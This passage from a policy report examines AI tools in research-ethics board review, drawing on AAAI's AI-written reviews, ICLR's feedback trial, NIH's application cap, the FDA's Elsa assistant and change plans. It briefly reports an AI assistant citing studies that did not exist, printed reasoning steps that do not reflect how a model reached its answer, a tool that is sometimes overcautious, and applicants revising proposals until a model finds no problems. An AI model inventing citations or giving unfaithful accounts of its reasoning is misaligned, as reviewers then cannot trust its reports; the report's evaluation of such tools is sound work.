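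Changing the order of work is a stronger remedy. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that AI check a review after the humans have finished, to find inconsistencies and overlooked issues. Reviewers who have already reached a view have less reason to defer to the AI. But the AI then saves no reading time, and the board has one more report to consider. A summary provided before the review saves time because reviewers read less of the original, but for the same reason they may miss what the summary left out. A board could use AI first on minor changes to approved studies and last on new full-board studies.

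### Confidentiality

Submissions contain details that researchers never publish. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a protocol that names the participating tribal community, which the later article would leave unnamed to protect the community's members. Sending that protocol to a commercial chatbot could break the researchers' promises to participants, especially if the company keeps the text or trains on it. Animal-research protocols can list room numbers and staff, a security risk for institutions that face threats from activists.

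EthicAlly asks users to confirm that they have removed personal information, and tells them that neither the app nor Anthropic keeps the proposal after producing the report. Grohmann does not think this is enough for a full-scale service. The protocol would still contain the tribe's name after personal names were removed.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest running a smaller open model on the institution's own servers, so that no data leaves the institution. Hosseini and colleagues object that this takes technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which could use up the savings. They cite figures from AAHRPP, the accreditor, showing that boards' annual budgets range from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. A board at the bottom of that range could hardly pay an engineer to maintain its own model, though several boards could share a model if they trusted each other with their files. An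 institution that already has a secure contract with an AI company could use that instead.

Confidentiality also limits the evidence. Fukataki and colleagues cite it as one reason that research on AI in ethics review is scarce, and they used fictional protocols, as Grohmann did. Hey and colleagues used a real proposal but could not publish it, so nobody else can repeat their comparison on the same text. To find out whether these tools work, boards will need to allow tests on real submissions, on servers that the boards control.

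### Uniform judgements

Boards often disagree with one another, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect greater consistency to be one of the main benefits of AI tools. A tool with a record of every past decision could keep a board from treating similar studies differently. They expect less consistency between boards than within a single board, particularly over social research, where the risks are more subjective than the known side effects of a drug.

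In the audit of American protocols, about one in six of the studies that boards exempted should not have been exempt. A model fine-tuned on such a board's decisions would consistently repeat its mistakes, and the model's agreement with past practice would look like accuracy. Grohmann has a similar worry about biomedical boards that are biased against interviews and fieldwork. The remedy is to correct a sample of past decisions before training on them, which takes reviewers' time at the start.

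If many boards used the same model, they would share its blind spots. In the US, the single-board rule has already made it much less likely that one board will notice what another missed, and a shared model would make it less likely still. Hosseini and colleagues add that applicants and boards may use models from the same company, which could make the reviews too favourable. Applicants could also revise a proposal until their own copy of the model found no more problems. Some revisions would improve the substance and others only the wording, and the board's copy might not be able to tell them apart.

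### Accountability

After an injury, investigators will ask why the board approved the study, and someone has to answer for the decision. Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that newer models can help, because they print the steps of their reasoning for people to check. Grohmann cites research showing that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A reviewer can still check whether the printed argument is sound. If it is, the board should adopt the argument as its own, and not present it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

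All three groups would leave the final decision to people. Hosseini and colleagues want regulations to state that an AI cannot vote or count towards a quorum. They also warn that including a human in the process does not guarantee proper review, since reviewers without training or incentives may approve whatever they get. Critics in Zhao's *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (2025) worry particularly that commercial review boards could put efficiency ahead of careful review. A hurried board could sign off on AI reports in bulk and still claim that a person had made every decision.

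A board could more easily check whether its reviewers are making the decisions themselves if it kept the tool's report on each submission, the reviewer's changes to it and the time between opening the file and signing it. If a reviewer changed nothing in 200 reports and spent two minutes on each, the board would know that the tool was in effect making the decisions.

### Whether refusing the tools is unethical

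Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that boards often lack what they need to work well, so reviews can be poor and useful research can be delayed. By extension, if a tool would help an overloaded board, refusing it also harms people, including patients who wait longer for a treatment and participants in risky studies that tired reviewers approve too easily. A board that refuses the tool to protect its members' judgement would then be putting its own working habits ahead of the people it exists to protect.

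This is persuasive only where a board is overloaded and the tool relieves the load. The records of American and British boards show no general backlog. Committees in Tanzania reported worse delays, but software cannot fix the lack of money behind some of them. It might help more with the shortage of experts there, by suggesting questions that no member would have known to ask. SPIRIT's interview *Chat-IRB?* reports that Seah, a designer of Chat-IRB, has argued in a separate article that such tools could build review capacity in poorer countries and protect them from sponsors who shop for lenient boards.

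The argument also depends on what would happen without the tool. An Austrian sociologist with no review committee is better off with EthicAlly's report than with nothing, even if the report is sometimes overcautious. A hospital board with experienced reviewers has more to lose by relying on the tool.

The argument for using these tools is strong for completeness checks, since errors do little harm and applicants can make the checks themselves. It is weak for suggesting levels of review, because a wrong suggestion can let a risky study skip board review and nobody has measured how often this would happen. A board can measure it at little risk by having the tool suggest levels for several months without showing them to reviewers, then comparing them with its own decisions.

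Even a very good tool would not be able to do all of the board's work. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) imagine a future in which AI does expert-level research with little or no supervision. AI prepares the ethics documents and predicts what approval will require, but people still verify the documents and sign off. If AI also lets scientists run many more studies, the extra documents could take reviewers more time than AI saves them.

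## What bodies facing a surge of submissions have done

Scientific conferences and research funders already receive more submissions than their reviewers can comfortably read. They have recruited more reviewers, added AI to the process, limited applications and given many submissions less attention. Review boards can borrow only some of these measures, because they spend the least time on the submissions that look safest and let them go ahead. A mistake can therefore expose people to harm, whereas a conference or funder that wrongly rejects a weak-looking submission after a quick read denies someone a publication or a grant.

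### AAAI: twice the papers, three times the committee

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest conferences on AI research, received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference. After removing those that broke its rules, it had about 23,000 to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the conference's chairs, reports a lower total of nearly 26,000 submitted papers, so the total depends on what is counted.

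The organisers expanded the programme committee, which reviews the papers, to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times its previous size. The number of members per paper therefore rose by about half. Some of the new capacity came from a "reciprocal" reviewer on each paper, an author who reviews in return for having work reviewed. Capacity therefore grows with demand, since each new group of authors brings new reviewers. A university could similarly require its active researchers to serve a term on the review board, though they would need training and could not review their own projects.

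AAAI also reviewed in two phases. In the first, according to AAAI, it assigned three reviewers and a senior member to each paper and rejected papers that got overwhelmingly negative reviews. The remaining papers went to more reviewers. Jenkins and Taylor say that every paper got at least two human reviews, so some of the assigned reviews apparently never arrived. They had not expected so much email from the roughly 70,000 authors, and the same question often came in thousands of times. In a board office with one employee, that kind of load would strain the employee long before it strained the reviewers.

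### AAAI's AI-written reviews

AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review an additional review, clearly labelled as AI-written. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built and ran the system, which they describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). A language model examined each paper in five steps, covering its problem and claims, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI paid.

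AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes a pilot in which the AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. People made all the decisions, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content. The pilot therefore gave the committee more to read and did not test whether AI could reduce the work.

Authors and committee members rated the reviews in a survey that drew 5,834 responses. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, most strongly for spotting technical errors. They also said that the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI reviews raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that they missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI reviews had changed their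 view of the paper.

AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions. Committee members returned 1,434 responses about the AI reviews, so at most about 5% of the committee took part, and respondents may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, which may be partly because the reviews had no scores and could not directly get a paper rejected.

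Biswas and colleagues also tested how many errors AAAI's system could find. They had a model plant single errors in copies of papers from the previous conference, then compared the system with a model given one simple instruction to review the paper.

| Planted error | Number | Found with a simple instruction | Found by AAAI's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and claims | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
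| Experiments | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did much better than the simple instruction, so a board that tries a chatbot for an afternoon will learn little about what a well-built tool can do. But the system still missed more than a third of the errors. The step devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the model dropped some findings when it combined its notes. A board that asks for short AI reports to save reviewers' time could lose findings the same way. The test did not compare the system with human reviewers or count false alarms.

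For review boards, the pilot is good evidence that software can process a very large number of documents quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that it can judge them well. Participants' most common complaint in written comments was that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty and importance, and a board's hardest questions are also about how much something matters. Confidentiality was also easier to protect than it would be for a board, because the system received only anonymous papers.

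A test in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) suggests that AAAI was wise to leave out scores. Verma's team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the two strongest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds. The 137 papers may have been better than the average submission, so o3 and GPT-5 may have been less lenient than their acceptance rates suggest. Still, the four models that accepted nearly everything would be useless for sorting submissions. Leniency would do more damage on a review board, where a generous score could send a risky study to light review.

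### ICLR's randomised trial

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, used AI to improve reviews written by people. Its submissions grew by 47% in 2024 and by 61% in 2025, when it received 11,603. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a tool that read finished reviews and commented on vague criticism, rude remarks and questions already answered in the paper (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Only the reviewer and the organisers saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

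The researchers randomly chose which reviews the tool would read. Of the 22,467 reviews chosen, 18,946 received comments. Most of the others were already good enough, and in 829 cases the comments failed automatic quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

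Those pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show what the tool can do for a willing reviewer. The average effect was much smaller, with reviews chosen for comments growing by 14 words more than the others. Papers with at least one such review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The tool saved reviewers no time, and because it was not meant to suggest new points, the trial could not show whether they caught more flaws.

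A review board could use a tool like this on its letters to researchers. Asking for the server name and deletion date, rather than asking a researcher to "clarify data handling", may avoid another round of letters, and fewer rounds would shorten the queue. The board could test this as the trial did, by using the tool on a random half of its letters and counting the rounds each study needs. The risk is low because a person has already written the letter and can ignore the comments.

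### The Texas A&M two-tier proposal

In Texas A&M University's interview *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), its public-health researchers Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson propose that journals use AI instead of people to review simpler work, such as one-time surveys and systematic literature reviews, and label these papers as AI-reviewed. Human reviewers would handle experiments, interview studies, studies that follow people over time, and other complex designs. People would also re-review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers and use any discrepancies to adjust the system.

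No journal has tested the plan. Using study design as the trigger has some advantages, since the design is usually obvious from the abstract and would divide submissions even if every author used AI. Some cases would be hard to classify, because many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), which the plan leaves to people.

Maddock and Patterson concede that authors could flood the first tier with AI-generated papers, but say that journals are already flooded and that the plan would contain the problem. They also expect promotion committees to give first-tier papers less credit. If committees don't, quick approval would encourage authors to produce even more AI-generated papers.

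Patterson says AI reviews are so far comparable to human ones but need more testing. The evidence is mixed. Babker (2026), in *AI-assisted peer review*, cites a comparison of GPT-4 with 720 comments by human reviewers on 20 medical articles. The model fully agreed with under 7% of the comments and had no match for 79%. This low agreement does not prove that the model was wrong, since human reviewers also disagree a lot. Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment at another AI conference in which two independent committees differed on about a quarter of their decisions.

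The plan would work poorly for research ethics because a study with a simple design can carry a serious risk. A one-time survey about domestic violence could endanger a participant if a partner saw the answers, while a complicated ten-year study of reading habits might harm nobody. Boards also cannot undo an injury the way a journal can correct or retract a bad paper. They could adopt the plan's random re-review, if they check enough cases to learn anything from it.

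### The NIH cap on applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, found evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead investigator, not counting training and conference grants. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, and its reviewers may not use AI for their critiques.

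NIH's cap of six applications a year could not have cut the total much. According to *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If those applicants had submitted ten each and the others an average of 1.5, the cap would have removed about 3% of applications. It might do more to prevent future growth, if many investigators would otherwise start using AI to submit ten or 20 applications a year.

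Applications have risen since then. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with small-business applications still to come. Several other things changed at the same time, so these figures do not show that the cap failed. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 delayed many review meetings. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) records fewer awards and longer waits for them in both of the last two years.

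Falling success rates probably raised demand too. The pseudonymous scientist DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, puts the success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%. At 20%, researchers submit five applications for each grant awarded, and at 13%, nearly eight. Many good proposals rejected in 2025 were resubmitted in 2026. Rejection therefore adds to a funder's load, and a cap of six does little to prevent this.

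NIH then reduced the attention each application gets. Reviewers used to discuss about half of the applications at their meetings and now discuss 30% to 35%. Three reviewers still write critiques of each application, but the summaries of the discussions are shorter. For the May 2026 round, the change would have cut discussions from about 16,800 to 11,200 if every meeting had adopted it. The middle third of applications can win funding without discussion. DrugMonkey, who served on a review panel that year, suspects that officials now rely less on the reviewers' rankings when they choose what to fund. NIH has kept its schedule going, but its figures don't show whether it funds worse science as a result.

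Investigators can also get around a cap by applying under a colleague's name. In comments on a separate NIH proposal to limit how many grants one person can hold, respondents warned that investigators could give up the formal lead role while still controlling the work, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). The application cap makes this harder by counting an application against every investigator who shares the lead.

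If a review board capped submissions per researcher and counted changes to approved studies, a researcher near the limit might put off reporting a safety problem or a necessary fix. The board could cap only new studies and exempt changes and reports of harm. Even then, some researchers might start work without approval. That danger is greater in research on people than in grant funding, because a researcher without a grant usually can't do the study at all.

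### The FDA's AI assistant and advance change plans

The FDA has given its reviewers an AI assistant and reduced the number of device changes they have to review. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a tool based on a language model, to help staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. Shortly before the launch, an FDA official said that the technology let him do review tasks in minutes instead of three days. In July, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist.

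Both accounts are anecdotes, and both can be true. An assistant saves time when a reviewer can check its answer quickly, as when comparing two labels, and saves much less when the reviewer has to look up every reference. A volunteer who reads ethics board submissions in the evening is also less likely to notice an invented study than an FDA reviewer, who is a full-time specialist and can ask a company for more data.

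The FDA's other measure is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A device maker submits the plan along with the device, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission. Any other change that would normally need FDA review still does.

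For a model that looks for tumours in scans, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new types of scanner and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans. If each update would take the FDA 10 hours to review and the plan takes 15, a maker that updates its model four times a year saves the FDA 25 hours in the first year and 40 in each later year.

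The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not require a new one, which could also save notified bodies work.

The advance change plan fits review boards best of these measures. Changes to approved studies make up the largest part of the workload at boards such as Mount Sinai's. A board could approve a protocol that states which updates the team may make to its model and which tests must come first. Updates within those limits would not need separate approval. For Project C, the emergency-department trial, the plan could allow retraining on recent patients but require board approval before the model uses a new kind of data, such as a patient's address.

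However, under this plan the developer runs the tests, and no outsider reviews the results before the new version goes into use. Small updates that each pass the test can add up to a model quite unlike the one the board approved, unless the plan requires each version to be compared with the original. Changing a model partway through a trial can also make the results hard to interpret, so boards have reason to allow fewer updates during a trial than the FDA allows after sale.

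### Review boards that already use AI

At least one commercial review board, Univo IRB, has put AI into its live workflow. The American company, which reviews drug and device trials, announced software that forecasts review times, automates repetitive tasks and flags complex issues for people to discuss. It says early users report cuts of "up to 60%" in average turnaround times. That figure describes the best case, and the company does not give the original times or the number of users. Faster paperwork is plausible, but the announcement includes no evidence on whether reviews catch as many problems as before.

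Advarra, a much larger commercial board, says it oversees more than half of all industry trials. *The Next Generation of CIRBI, the Technology Powering Advarra's IRB* (Peterson, 2026) describes a new submission system that lays the foundation for AI-powered workflows. The company promises that people will always make the decisions about ethics and participant protection. Because Advarra oversees so many trials, a tool that overlooked one kind of risk could miss it in thousands of them, but Advarra could also measure the tool's errors far more precisely than a university could.

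Public institutions have mostly started by helping applicants. In June 2025, the review board at Appalachian State University in North Carolina launched a proofreading tool that comments on an uploaded draft within 30 seconds, noting inconsistencies, unclear passages and whether the study might be exempt. The university says the tool does not replace the board's review. It also says more than 80% of the applications it receives each year need some kind of edit. If that share has not fallen after a year or two, the tool is not saving reviewers much work. The tool's comments on exemption deserve more caution, since boards themselves often get exemptions wrong.

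The University of California, San Francisco, has worked with the software company Huron on a similar tool. A UC Tech conference session, *AI your IRB*, covers a proof of concept that checks determinations, fills in checklists and flags gaps in FDA-regulated research. The team ultimately wants it to review the whole application before the researcher submits it. In Britain, the Health Research Authority tested AI on past applications with the applicants' permission, and said in a blog post that it hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025. Past applications are a safe place to start because no current study depends on the results.

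### When AI writes the submissions and reviews them

AI can increase the number of submissions and then help review bodies cope with the increase, which makes it easier for applicants to send still more. Babker calls this a feedback loop and worries about research in which AI helps to do the work, write it up and judge it. This is already partly true of scientific publishing. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers had used AI while reviewing papers. The machine-learning conference ICML gave authors AI feedback on their papers before its 2026 deadline, and reports that this helped them fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments. It expects submissions to keep growing exponentially.

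Growth in submissions can quickly use up the time that AI saves. If AI cuts the human time per submission by 40%, a 67% rise in submissions brings total human time back to its original level. ICLR's submissions rose by almost that much in one year, and AAAI's roughly doubled. AAAI's AI reviews did not cut human time, so each extra paper still needed as many human reviewers as before.

The loop should be weaker for research ethics. Conferences and funders reject most of what they receive, and many rejected authors resubmit elsewhere. Ethics boards approve most studies after some changes, so fewer come back as new submissions. Recruiting patients also takes money and staff, which limits how many trials a team can run, however fast it writes protocols. Online surveys and studies of existing data have no such limit. Boards exempt many of these, so a surge would fall mainly on the staff who decide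 exemptions, and usually nobody else would review the studies they exempt.

Automated review also burdens applicants. Babker warns that automatic checks can make authors reformat data or rerun analyses, sometimes because of a false alarm, and that researchers with little money or support suffer most. Many applicants will use AI to answer the questions. A board could then receive longer and more polished files even though neither the applicants nor the board has thought harder about the participants. Applicants may also try to influence the tool's output, so a favourable report from it should never be enough to send a study to lighter review.

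A board can tell whether new submissions are taking up the time AI saves by recording the human minutes spent on each decision and the number of new studies per investigator. If the minutes fall while the studies per investigator rise, AI is saving time on each study, but the board may have as much work as before. In that case, a cap on new studies or a fee for each one would reduce its workload more than a faster tool would.
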